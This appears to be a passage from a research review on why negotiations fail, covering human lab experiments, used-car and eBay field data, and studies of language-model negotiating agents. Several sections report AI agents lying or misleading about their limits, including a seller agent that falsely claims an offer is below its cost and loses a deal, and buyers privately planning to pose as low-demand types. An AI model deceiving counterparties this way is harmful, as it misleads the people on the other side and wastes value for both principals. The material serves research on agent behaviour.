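Roth and co-authors also ran experiments in which people bargained over points that were worth more money to one side than to the other. Camerer and colleagues report that 10 to 20% of these negotiations failed, although in theory none should have. Many failed because the two sides disagreed about what was fair. One wanted to split the points equally and the other wanted to split the money equally, and each favored the split that gave it more. Two AI agents could fail to agree for the same reason, even if neither ever misstated its limit.

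### Issues on which both sides want the same thing

People also lose value when they do reach a deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* recounts that Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 studies in 1996 and found that in one in five agreements, the parties wanted the same outcome on some issue but agreed to a different one, which left both worse off.

Bluffing is one possible cause, since O'Connor and Carnevale found that people sometimes feign opposition on such an issue. But honest people can make the same mistake, because negotiators often assume that their interests are opposed and can keep assuming it even as they learn otherwise. The one-in-five figure therefore combines the effects of bluffs, silence and wrong assumptions.

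A procurement experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, described in the same paper, isolates deliberate silence better. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most and could choose whether to recommend it. In one case that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, so both sides stood to gain from it. Only 42% of suppliers recommended it before the auction that set the price, when competition could have passed the savings on to the buyer. After the auction, 94% of the winning suppliers did. The suppliers evidently understood that they and the buyer wanted the same location, and many kept quiet until competition could no longer lower the price. The buyer in this experiment could still learn the information in time to use it, but in many negotiations nobody returns to the question once the price is fixed.

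*LLM Information Fiduciaries* gives a rough idea of how much people leave out when they bargain directly. Pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain by text. For 75 of the pairs that reached a deal, a language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which would take effect only if both accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 pairs. The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 cases and added other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements included any terms besides the price.

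So most pairs had apparently left some value behind, but it is hard to say how much because the experiment had no points or payoffs to compare before and after. Participants who received a proposal rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't, but some of the difference may reflect enjoyment of the extra attention. Some of the added terms may also be ones that nobody would have opposed or missed. The pairs may have left the added terms out because they didn't think of them, which a rule against bluffing wouldn't fix.

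### Agreeing on who gives way

In the games of chicken described earlier, bargainers lose most when neither side gives way. Crawford's survey covers experiments on a related game called *battle of the sexes*, in which two people want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Without communication, they chose the same option 41% of the time. This rose to 55% when both could announce their intentions at once, and to 63% with several rounds of announcements. When only one of them could speak, they matched 95% of the time, nearly always on the speaker's preferred option.

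More communication is therefore not always better. Two people who both announce what they want can be no closer to agreement than before, whereas an announcement from only one of them leads to an agreement that favors the speaker over the person who can't reply.

An outsider's suggestion can also work if it treats both sides alike. In another experiment in the survey, people chose among three equally good and fair outcomes. They coordinated 98% of the time after a public, non-binding suggestion, compared with 40% without one. When the suggestion was unfair to one of them, they coordinated on it only 16% of the time. A platform for AI agents could easily make such suggestions, for example by naming a default split. Both principals would have to see the default as fair, and in negotiations with hidden limits, even an equal split requires knowing how much there is to divide.

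### Why people beat the theory, and whether software could

People do better than the theory predicts mainly when they can talk, so the explanation probably lies in how they treat each other's claims. Part of the explanation is that many people dislike lying. Possajennikov and Saran cite experiments in which people report private information honestly even though a lie would pay better. In their own study, they asked some participants to report their limits instead of naming a price, with the same rules and payoffs. Some people were honest more often under this wording, but not enough to change the surplus. Lying may also take effort. Sopher and Sopher describe a brain-imaging study that concluded that honesty is more automatic and that deceiving or suspecting someone takes more mental work.

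Software can invent a false limit with almost no effort. A developer could train an agent to avoid false statements, though, and every copy would then be equally reluctant to make them, which might make agents more predictable than people. Kartik's model suggests that listeners could then correct for any exaggeration. But a reluctance to make false statements does little to prevent shading. Most of Possajennikov and Saran's participants shaded their offers, and Valley and colleagues found that only about 10% offered their true limit when they couldn't talk. The stakes were also small, typically $15 to $45 a session in Sopher and Sopher's experiment. A principal with a large contract at stake might not accept an agent that is reluctant to make false statements.

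Reciprocity looks easier to reproduce. Two agents could reveal their limits in stages, each narrowing the range a little only after the other had done so. Each would need to know whether the other's disclosures were true, but neither would need feelings. Ellingsen and colleagues' participants had seen how their partner behaved in an earlier game. An agent would need something similar, such as a reliable record of the other agent's past conduct. The risk of a bad record would do little to deter dishonesty if a principal could discard that record by starting a new agent under a new name.

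Rapport is probably the human advantage that transfers least to AI agents. Valley and colleagues found the largest gains when people negotiated face to face, but AI agents mostly exchange text. People's results with text range from above the theoretical bound to slightly worse than with no communication. Agents could still copy the method that successful pairs used, which was to agree on one price and both submit it. They can't as easily copy whatever made people state their limits honestly enough for that price to suit them both.

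## Records of real bargaining between people

Records of real bargaining rarely show the worst terms either side would accept, so when a negotiation fails, we usually can't tell whether a worthwhile deal was possible. Larsen's *The losses from failed negotiations* reports that nearly all academic studies of real bargaining have avoided this problem by assuming that the two sides always reach a deal when a worthwhile one is possible.

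### Estimating limits that nobody recorded

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated the losses at American wholesale auctions, where used-car dealers buy from other dealers, banks and rental companies. The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car between 2007 and 2010. Each seller gives the auction house a secret minimum price before the bidding. If the highest bid is lower, that bidder can bargain with the seller through the auction house, which phones each side in turn. Each can accept, make a counteroffer or quit.

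The estimate takes four steps:

1. **Buyers' limits.** As the price rises, bidders should drop out when it reaches their limit. The auction ends when only one bidder remains, so the final price is the limit of the last bidder to drop out. From many such prices, Larsen works out how buyers' limits are distributed.
2. **Sellers' limits.** A seller who accepts $6,000 has a limit of $6,000 or less, and one who quits at that price has a limit of at least $6,000. A seller who makes a counteroffer could be in either group. If 60% accept, 25% quit and 15% counter, then between 60% and 75% of sellers have limits below $6,000. (These percentages are an illustration.)
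3. **Actual deals.** Larsen estimates which combinations of buyer and seller reach a deal, using the secret minimum prices, the auction prices and the outcomes.
4. **Lost deals.** The last step compares those deals with the ones that would happen if every buyer whose limit was above the seller's bought the car.

The method assumes that sellers won't accept a loss or walk away from a profitable price, but it doesn't assume that they play any particular equilibrium. The estimated loss also accounts for later chances to sell, because a seller who can offer the car again next week has a higher minimum price today.

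For cars sold by dealers, about 35% of negotiations failed. In roughly half to two thirds of those failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Larsen's figures imply that 21 to 26% of worthwhile deals were lost. The lost value averaged between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation, or 17 to 23% of the available surplus. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large institutions, the loss was 12 to 20% of the surplus.

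### Most of the loss was avoidable

These losses are close to the 16% in the uniform model, but hidden limits alone can't explain them. Larsen calculates that even with those limits hidden, the best voluntary scheme would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation. A buyer who has just outbid everyone else usually values the car well above the seller's limit. That leaves less doubt that a deal is worthwhile, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem nearly disappears.

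The table compares actual bargaining over dealers' cars with three other procedures. The figures are average gains per negotiation, given as ranges because Larsen can only put upper and lower bounds on the sellers' limits.

| Procedure | Total gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary scheme | $2,397–5,029 | $553–701 | $1,844–4,328 |
| Seller makes one final offer | $2,344–4,999 | $474–649 | $1,870–4,349 |
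| Buyer makes one final offer | $1,776–4,332 | $1,416–3,962 | $360–370 |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | $822–845 | $1,171–3,088 |

Letting the seller make a single final offer would recover almost all of the loss without either side disclosing its limit. But buyers would gain less than they do now. Sellers would also need to know roughly what buyers will pay, and they would have to refuse to reopen the talks.

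Larsen suggests several reasons why the actual bargaining does worse. The dealers may have settled into a poor equilibrium, alternating offers may be an inefficient procedure, or better procedures may require too much knowledge of the market to be practical. All of these problems stem from hidden limits, so they might also disappear if both sides knew each other's limits.

No group of dealers had to disclose their limits, however, so we can't compare honest bargaining with the ordinary kind. Full disclosure could have recovered at most the 17 to 23% from these negotiations, and a ban on false statements might have recovered much less. The records contain prices and decisions but no claims about limits, and dealers could have lost these deals just by shading their offers. There is some sign that sellers set their secret minimums high. When they accepted the auction price at their first chance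 to respond, it averaged $6,003, while their secret minimum averaged $7,132. Buyers never saw that minimum, so setting it high wasn't lying to them.

The auction seems to prevent a lot of waste by finding a keen buyer. Larsen estimates that 39 to 45% of the surplus would be lost if the seller bargained with a randomly chosen buyer instead. That estimate may be more relevant to two AI agents that meet without an auction first, although the sellers here were still bargaining under this market's habits and rules.

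### Haggling on eBay

Sellers on eBay can list an item at a fixed price and invite lower offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) analysed over 25 million of these negotiations in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. At the time, each side could make up to three offers, and the other had 48 hours to answer each one.

About 45% of negotiations ended in a deal. Buyers' first offers averaged 61% of the listed price, and the bargained price averaged 73%. Sellers accepted a third of first offers immediately, declined 40% and made a counteroffer to the rest. Buyers who received a counteroffer accepted it 17% of the time and declined it 58%.

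We can't work out from the agreement rate how many worthwhile deals failed. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimates this from the offers. A buyer who offers $150 must be willing to pay at least that much, and a seller who asks for $180 must be willing to accept it. This alone leaves a very wide range of possible limits on what each would pay or accept, so the paper also assumes, for example, that buyers who make higher offers tend to have higher limits.

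For one popular phone, buyers and sellers made a deal in 27.6% of negotiations, but in at least 50.8% the buyer was willing to pay more than the lowest price the seller would accept. At least 46% of the deals that could have benefited both sides therefore failed. Across 36 products, this lower bound ranged from 18% to 54%, with a median of 37%.

Sellers can secretly instruct eBay to accept any offer above one price and decline any offer below another. Freyberger and Larsen estimated sellers' limits without using these instructions, and the estimates were consistent with them. This makes the result more credible, though it still depends on the assumptions about offers. The 37% is a share of deals, not of surplus, and the failed deals may have been the less valuable ones.

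The minimum failure rate was higher when the buyer had more experience or the seller had more reviews, though this doesn't prove that the actual rate was higher. Backus and colleagues found that experienced buyers paid less, so experience may help people claim a larger share of the value without helping them complete more deals.

Many people avoid haggling over cheap items altogether. According to Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, buyers of items listed for under $50 are relatively more likely to pay the asking price, and sellers of cheap items are more likely to accept an offer than to haggle. This suggests that each negotiation has a fixed cost in time and effort. AI agents could make that cost very small. They might then haggle over many purchases that people now complete at the listed price, and some of those sales would fail. (This is an inference, not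 a finding from eBay.)

### Meeting halfway

Backus and colleagues found that about 7% of offers on eBay were exactly halfway between the previous two, and that these were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than their generosity alone would predict. A buyer who opens at 50% of the listed price may even do better than one who opens at 55%. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a preference for halfway offers in seven settings, including housing, injury claims and rickshaw fares.

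Splitting the difference produces a price that depends on where each side chose to start, even though it may look fair. Suppose a seller asks for 110 and a buyer offers 70, so the midpoint is 90. If the seller had asked for 120, the midpoint would have been 95. If the buyer had also lowered its offer to 60, the midpoint would have returned to 90. Mutual exaggeration can therefore cancel out in the price, as it does in the sealed-offer game, but only if both sides still agree to meet at the midpoint.

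Backus and colleagues looked at negotiations that ended with the seller's answer to the buyer's second offer. Sellers who accepted had been lowering their price by $13.37 per offer, compared with $5.64 for those who declined. Buyers in the failed negotiations had made larger concessions than those in the successful ones. The failed negotiations also involved more expensive items and started further apart, so the sellers' firmness may not have caused the failures. Some of the sellers who declined were probably bluffing, while others really couldn't go lower, but their offers look the same.

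The text of people's messages might help to separate the two, but the public eBay data record only whether people sent messages. Backus and Tadelis describe a separate study, with Thomas Blake and Jett Pettus, that analysed the text. eBay's German site didn't let people attach messages to offers until May 2016, when it introduced the feature for desktop users well before mobile users. Comparing the two groups showed that messages made bargaining 7% more likely to succeed for those who chose to send them.

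The benefit grew over the first four weeks as sellers learned what to write. Experienced sellers were polite but not effusive, and they pointed out fees that buyers might not expect, so at least some of the useful talk was about ordinary facts of the sale. One explanation for why talk helped in the laboratory is that people became more honest about their limits, but the study doesn't show whether that also happened here.

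### Round prices as a signal

A seller can hint that they would accept a low price by listing an item at a round number. Backus and colleagues found that items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8 to 12% lower than similar items at more precise prices, but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. In an earlier version of the study, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015) estimated that the offers also arrived 6 to 11 days sooner, and found similar patterns in real estate.

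The seller's limit determines whether a round price is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a precise listing has a 40% chance of selling for $100, while a round one has a 48% chance of selling for $90. A seller with a limit of $20 expects to gain $32 from the precise listing and $33.60 from the round one. A seller with a limit of $60 expects to gain $16 from the precise listing and $14.40 from the round one, so the precise listing is better. A round price can therefore be a credible signal of a low limit, because sellers with high limits have no reason to copy it.

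Psychologists had a simpler explanation, which was that round prices are a mistake. Backus and Tadelis summarize three tests of the signalling account:

- **Sellers must get something in return.** The higher chance of a sale compensates them for the lower offers.
- **Round prices must come from more willing sellers.** When buyers offered the same percentage discount, sellers with round prices were much more likely to accept.
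- **Buyers must notice.** They were much more likely to click on round-priced items in the search results, before they had started to bargain.

A pricing mistake could explain the lower offers, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the same sellers accept larger discounts or attract more clicks. Backus and Tadelis consider the evidence on buyers' beliefs less direct than the rest. Still, the three findings together make a good case that some sellers voluntarily reveal that they are eager to sell. They accept a lower price, and the item is more likely to reach someone who wants it.

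### Strikes, ransoms and slow replies

Strikes are the classic example of costly delay, and research on real bargaining long concentrated on them and on labour negotiations in general. Ausubel and colleagues ask why a union and a firm don't agree at the start to the terms they will eventually accept, since both would save what the strike costs them.

Private information is one explanation for strikes. A firm may hold out through a long strike to prove that it can't afford a raise, just as a buyer can wait to prove that their limit is low. Ausubel and colleagues also mention explanations that don't require hidden limits, such as uncertain commitments or multiple equilibria, some of which include a strike.

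The mere existence of strikes therefore can't settle which account is right. The terms of settlement are more informative. If firms use strikes to prove that they are less profitable, longer strikes should end in lower wages. In the simple war of attrition between equally impatient sides, by contrast, whoever gives way gets the same share whether it happens on the second day or the fiftieth. (This comparison follows from the models discussed earlier.)

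Attila Ambrus, Eric Chaney and Igor Salitsky tested the same idea on records of thousands of captives ransomed from pirates in Algiers between 1575 and 1692. They used the distances between the captives' home towns, the cities where the negotiating teams were based and the ports to isolate the effect of delay. Fong and Waisman (2025) report in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* that longer delays in these negotiations led to lower ransoms, as private-information models predict. Larsen reports that Ambrus and his coauthors estimated an efficiency loss of 14%. Their data include only captives whose ransoms were agreed, so the data can't show how many negotiations ended in an impasse.

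Delays on eBay are much shorter. Fong and Waisman found that sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer and buyers took 6.1. People who reply slowly may also differ in other ways, so the study used each person's delay in an earlier, unrelated negotiation to predict their delay in the current one. Doubling the seller's delay reduced the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, while a slower buyer had no clear effect.

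Sellers who priced their items high relative to similar goods also tended to reply more slowly, so buyers may have been right to treat a slow reply as a sign of a high minimum price. Buyers may also have lost interest while they waited. Fong and Waisman can't tell whether sellers delayed on purpose, and a seller who was just away from the computer could lose a sale by seeming reluctant.

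## Experiments with language-model agents as supplied

In laboratory games where both sides submitted sealed offers, people lost roughly a quarter of the surplus. Agents built on language models usually lose far less in similar experiments, if losses from delay are excluded. Most of these agents use models as released, with instructions on how to negotiate but no extra negotiation training.

### Misleading claims and almost no failed deals

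In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model negotiate over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The agents played Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, but each also sent a message with every offer, and the pair had up to six rounds to reach a deal. Five models each played 80 negotiations in which both agents knew both limits, and another 80 in which each agent knew only its own limit and the range in which the other's lay.

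When both limits were hidden, the agents regularly misled each other. A language model read each transcript alongside the true limits and rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet. Sellers averaged between 0.96 and 1.35, depending on the model, and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81. In one negotiation, a seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. (A judge from another company ranked the experiments almost identically but drew the line between lying and misleading in a different place.)

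Yet only 2 of these 400 negotiations ended without a deal, the same number as when both agents knew both limits. Every model reached a deal in at least 97.5% of its negotiations under both conditions. Agreement took 4.0 rounds on average with hidden limits and 3.9 with known ones. Bluffing by both sides therefore caused almost no failed deals or delay. (The totals and averages are calculated from the published rates.)

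But it could hardly have destroyed much, because the seller's limit was never above the buyer's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 suited every possible pair. The agents could work this out from the ranges in their prompts. If a seller said it needed $2.50, the buyer could tell this was false. In theory, every deal can also go through in this case, so the result doesn't show what happens when the other side can't rule out that a bluff is true.

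### A tournament that included hopeless cases

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, removed that certainty. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, each of which bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Every pair bargained over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and in the other 200 no price suited both. The agents didn't know whether a deal was possible. They alternated offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Their prompts advised them to open aggressively and then make smaller and smaller concessions, so both sides were following instructions when they shaded their offers.

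They made 94% of the worthwhile deals. The table shows the percentage for each pairing.

| Buyer's agent | Seller: o3 | Seller: GPT-4.1 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
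| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 83.3 |

OpenAI's o3 made the toughest opening offers. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its limit, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. Two copies of o3 still reached a deal in a larger share of their negotiations than any other pair. The model also took the largest share of the surplus as both buyer and seller.

This seems to be because o3 didn't stick to its opening price. In each round it gave up 55% of the gap between its asking price and its limit, more than any other seller. At that rate, a seller with a limit of 100 that opens at 304 would next ask for 192, then 141, then 119. An extreme opening price that falls this quickly delays a deal by a few rounds but rarely prevents it.

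Conceding slowly and conceding quickly were both associated with missed deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly than any other seller and missed 8% of its worthwhile deals, the highest share in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and missed almost 14% of its worthwhile deals. Its negotiations were the shortest, and Bergemann and colleagues link its low deal rate to walking away too often. These patterns come from only five models, which differ in many other ways, so o3's success may owe as much to better reasoning as to its bargaining style.

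In the hopeless cases, the agents correctly ended without a deal about 99% of the time. About four in five of the exceptions involved o3 as the buyer. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Such a sale destroys value because the item goes to a buyer who values it less than the seller does. The theories of bluffing discussed so far don't account for this loss of value, since they assume that no bargainer accepts a loss.

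The tournament was harder than Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, but still fairly easy. For a second-hand item advertised at $100, the seller's limit could be anywhere from $30 to $45 and the buyer's from $20 to $105. Every seller would accept a fixed price of $45, and at that price about 89% of the worthwhile deals would go through, with 98% of the surplus. These percentages are calculated from the published sampling rule for Craigslist items, which made up 60% of the catalogue. By contrast, when the buyer's and seller's limits are drawn evenly from the same range, even the best voluntary scheme loses 16% of the surplus.

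### Slow agreement and the patience written into a prompt

Agents that nearly always reach a deal can still lose value by taking too long. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but when each round carried a cost, delay destroyed 21 to 34% of the surplus.

The lower figure applies when each round of delay shrinks both sides' gains by 10%, and the higher when it shrinks the buyer's by 60% and the seller's by 10%. An exchange of messages between two agents would rarely reduce gains that much. If each round shrank them by 0.1%, reaching a deal in the third round would lose only about 0.2%. Larger losses are plausible if each round takes days because a manager has to approve every offer.

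The agents sped up only somewhat when delay reduced the value of a deal. They averaged 4.02 rounds when their prompts didn't mention any loss from delay, 3.39 when both sides lost 10% a round, and still 2.63 when the buyer lost 60% a round. Stronger models took longer than weaker ones, apparently because they kept improving the terms instead of accepting an early offer.

Not counting delay, the agents lost 4.6% of the surplus, and only a quarter of that loss came from failed deals. Nearly two thirds came from poor terms in otherwise sound contracts, because the contracts set a quantity as well as a payment and the wrong quantity wastes value. The rest came from contracts that lost money for one party.

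Bluffing may explain some of the poor terms. In their private reasoning, buyers that expected high demand sometimes planned to pose as buyers that expected low demand, and they ordered 7% less than the efficient quantity. Liang and Xu caution that the small orders don't prove that the buyers were posing.

Only the buyer had private information about demand, but both principals could misstate how patient they were. Liang and Xu distinguish a principal's *economic patience*, which depends on what delay actually costs it, from its agent's *strategic patience*, the cost of delay written into the agent's prompt. In the experiment, both agents saw both stated costs, so a false statement also misled the other side.

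Liang and Xu varied the loss per round stated in one agent's prompt, kept the other side's stated loss at 10% a round, and calculated the payoffs using the principal's real loss. When the real loss was 10% a round, stating it truthfully worked best on average for all nine models as sellers, but for only four as buyers. When the real loss was 30%, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt claimed a loss of only 10%, so a seller who loses a lot from delay often has a reason to hide it.

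Liang and Xu left the case where both principals choose what to claim for later work. Their results do suggest that claims of patience slow things down. Negotiations took 3.09 rounds when the buyer's stated loss was 30% a round, and 3.39 when it was 10%. If the buyer really lost 30% a round, the extra delay would cost it about a tenth of its gain. (This last figure is a calculation from the published averages.)

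Conversation seems to have helped slightly more than it hurt. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of surplus from 95.4% to 92.8%, while the average negotiation lengthened from 2.98 to 3.15 rounds. The restriction kept agents from lying in words, but it also kept them from saying anything useful.

### Agents that know each other's limits

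*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of full disclosure so far. It tested ten models, mostly from 2026, in three kinds of trade, and varied what each agent's prompt revealed about the other side. Because the prompts made the disclosures, they were automatic and always accurate, so the study did not test the effect of forbidding agents to lie.

In the simplest game, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. Each agent knew that both limits could be anywhere from 20 to 100. The experimenters used only pairs of limits for which a deal was worthwhile, but told the agents this only when the information condition called for it. The agents could send two, four or six messages in total, and the last message could only accept or refuse an offer.

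Many more deals failed here. When two copies of GPT-5.1 had four messages and knew that a worthwhile price existed but not each other's limits, they reached a deal 70% of the time. When they knew both limits, this rose to 93%. With six messages, the same information raised Grok 4.7's rate from 80% to 100%. Each percentage comes from 30 negotiations.

Disclosure could also make the split very uneven. Erdogan and colleagues score each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. Under full disclosure, Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, although every deal went through. The score fell because value shifted from one side to the other, while the total did not shrink. When Grok 4.7's seller made the first offer, it took 98.7% of the surplus. A principal whose agent had to respond to such an offer would have little reason to welcome disclosure, so a disclosure rule acceptable to both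 principals probably has to fix the split too.

Disclosure helped most when the agents had little to gain from a deal. When two different models negotiated over a surplus of at most 15, disclosure raised the average score for all six pairs, by between 0.08 and 0.78. When the surplus was above 35, the effect ranged from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.09. This fits the theory that hidden limits mainly endanger deals with a small surplus.

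One of these small deals failed after the seller lied about its cost. The seller's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, had a limit of 22.4, and the GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller privately noted that this would earn it 2.6, but replied that 25 was below its cost. The buyer inferred that the seller's cost was probably a little above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and the two sides lost a combined surplus of 4.2.

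A calculating bluffer would have accepted the offer of 26, since it had no more chances to bargain. The deal failed because the seller lied and then kept up the lie when it was no longer useful.

Other deals failed through simple mistakes. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer with a limit of 41.4 accepted a price of 55 even though it had concluded in its private reasoning that it should refuse. The software blocked the sale, and the two sides lost a surplus of 6.4. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal at a loss in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew only its own limit, and in none when it knew both limits.

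### When more information does harm

The second game tested integrative trade. Each agent had several units of one resource and one unit of another, and placed more value on the resource the other agent had plenty of. The agents could swap units but couldn't use money. Each knew either the order of the other's priorities or the exact value the other placed on each resource.

Some models did better with rankings than with exact values. GPT-6 Sol secured 98% of the possible gains when it knew only the rankings and 91% when it knew the exact values, while GPT-5.1 fell from 97% to 88%. Other models did better with exact values, including Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 72% to 86%. With ten resources instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and nine of the ten models achieved larger gains with exact values than with rankings.

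Exact values can reduce the total because they show an agent how bad a deal the other side might still accept. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only each other's priorities swapped two units for two and secured the maximum gain. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit and got two. That was better for it, but the total fell to 75% of the maximum, because a unit stayed with the side that valued it less. With money, the same agent could have swapped two for two and asked for a payment as well. (The point about money is an inference.)

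These results suggest a rule that would require agents to disclose only the order of their priorities. Conversation can provide some of the same benefit without a rule. When agents knew only their own values, extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 points when it already knew everything. Some agents also recognized misleading claims. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 said no trade could benefit both sides, but a Gemini agent challenged this and secured the best possible exchange.

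Full disclosure did the most damage in the third game, an auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price without any discussion. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

When agents knew only how the buyers' and sellers' limits ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 secured 95% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 secured 97%. When they knew everyone's exact limits, their shares fell to 64% and 62%. Gains fell for nine of the ten models. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but many bids were too low to meet the asks.

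Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer's limit is 90 and a seller's is 30. If they don't know each other's limits, the buyer may bid 65 and the seller may ask 50, and they trade. If they do know, the buyer may bid 45, expecting the seller to accept, while the seller asks 75 for the same reason, and they don't trade. This resembles the game of chicken between two principals who commit to tough demands at the same time. Hidden limits mostly prevent deals with small gains, but here the losses were worst where the possible gains were largest.

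A rule of full disclosure might therefore backfire if the agents still had to bargain over the split, especially with only one chance to name a price. Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator in the two-resource game. The mediator proposed the trade it thought would create the largest total gain, and each agent could accept or refuse. When the mediator had exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum total gain. In the same markets, they had done better with less information when they negotiated directly.

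### Why the number of deals can mislead

An agent needs very little skill to reach a deal almost every time. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models against a scripted opponent, along with a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room to concede in each offer. The program closed 99.9% of the worthwhile deals, as many as the best language model.

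Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of these deals, but the share of the surplus they won for their principal ranged from 52% to 69%. In a sale with a single price, this range reflects how the two sides split the value, not how much of it they wasted. Each model also faced a script, so the experiment can't show how two bluffing models affect each other. It is still a useful warning that a deal rate of 99% may only mean that one side keeps giving way.

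When agents can choose how much to trade, avoiding failed offers can also waste value. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each group was all people, all language models or all *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate the other players' values from the offers they accept and refuse, then make the offer with the highest expected gain.

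The Bayesian agents made aggressive offers that the other players often rejected, yet they secured 74 to 80% of the possible surplus. Each rejection used up a turn, but the agents learned something from it about the other players' values. The language models made cautious offers that were usually accepted. In the version with three colours, they secured at most 62% of the surplus, close to the 59% that people secured. The language models dated from 2024, so their caution may not be typical of current ones, but getting offers accepted is different from creating value whichever model is used.

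### Why so few deals fail

Easy experimental designs explain much of the low failure rates. About 0.5% of deals failed when the two sides' limits couldn't overlap, 6% when they overlapped a little, and up to 30% in the results above when they overlapped completely and the agents had only a few messages. Better models don't explain the low rates. Grok 4.7 is much newer than any model in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, and it still missed a fifth of its deals when it didn't know the other side's limit.

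Another possible explanation is that developers train language models to be agreeable. Liang and Xu cite a study by Kirshner and co-authors that found the models more eager to agree than people are. But agreeable agents should also accept bad deals, and most of the agents in these experiments rarely did. Agents in the tournament walked away from about 99% of the hopeless cases, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment only one of the 13 models agreed to a deal when none was worthwhile.

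A narrower version of this explanation fits better. The agents refuse losses, but they keep conceding when a calculating bargainer would hold out. When further rounds lose little value, the agents have time to back down from their bluffs. Extra rounds alone would not be enough, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to any number of rounds when limits overlap.

If this is right, some of the cost of bluffing has moved from failed deals to delay, which most of these experiments treat as free. The agents in the tournament took between six and seven rounds on average. If each round had shrunk the gains by 1%, delay would have cost about 5% of the surplus, nearly as much as the failed deals. (Honest agents would need some rounds too, so bluffing would not be to blame for all of it.)

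Many of the experiments also pair a model with a copy of itself, which might make agreement easier, but the effect looks small. In the tournament, pairs of copies made 95.4% of their worthwhile deals, and pairs of different models made 93.5%. The strongest models Liang and Xu tested, which came from three companies, agreed in all 1,440 of their negotiations with each other.

Giving both agents the same instructions may affect the results more than giving them the same model. In most of these experiments, the researchers gave both sides similar and fairly moderate prompts. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, participants wrote their own prompts, and one of these produced the ruthless agent that others routinely walked away from. Liang and Xu, summarizing the same competition, report that warmth in an agent's language strongly influenced its results. Principals who tell their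 agents to win no matter what could therefore see many more failed deals than the experiments with moderate prompts suggest.

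## Experiments with agents trained to win

A developer can also train an agent to bargain harder. If training rewards the agent only for what its own side gains, it may learn to bluff without being asked to. If such agents earn more, both sides will want one, and two may end up negotiating with each other.

Researchers usually train negotiating agents with *reinforcement learning*. The agent negotiates many times, a program scores each result, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the agent that learns at the same time. More often, researchers keep the opponent fixed. The agent then learns tactics that work against that opponent but may be far too aggressive against one that has also learned to bargain hard.

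### Early experiments

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The networks first imitated 5,808 conversations between people. One copy then practised against another that stayed fixed, because their language drifted away from English when both copies learned.

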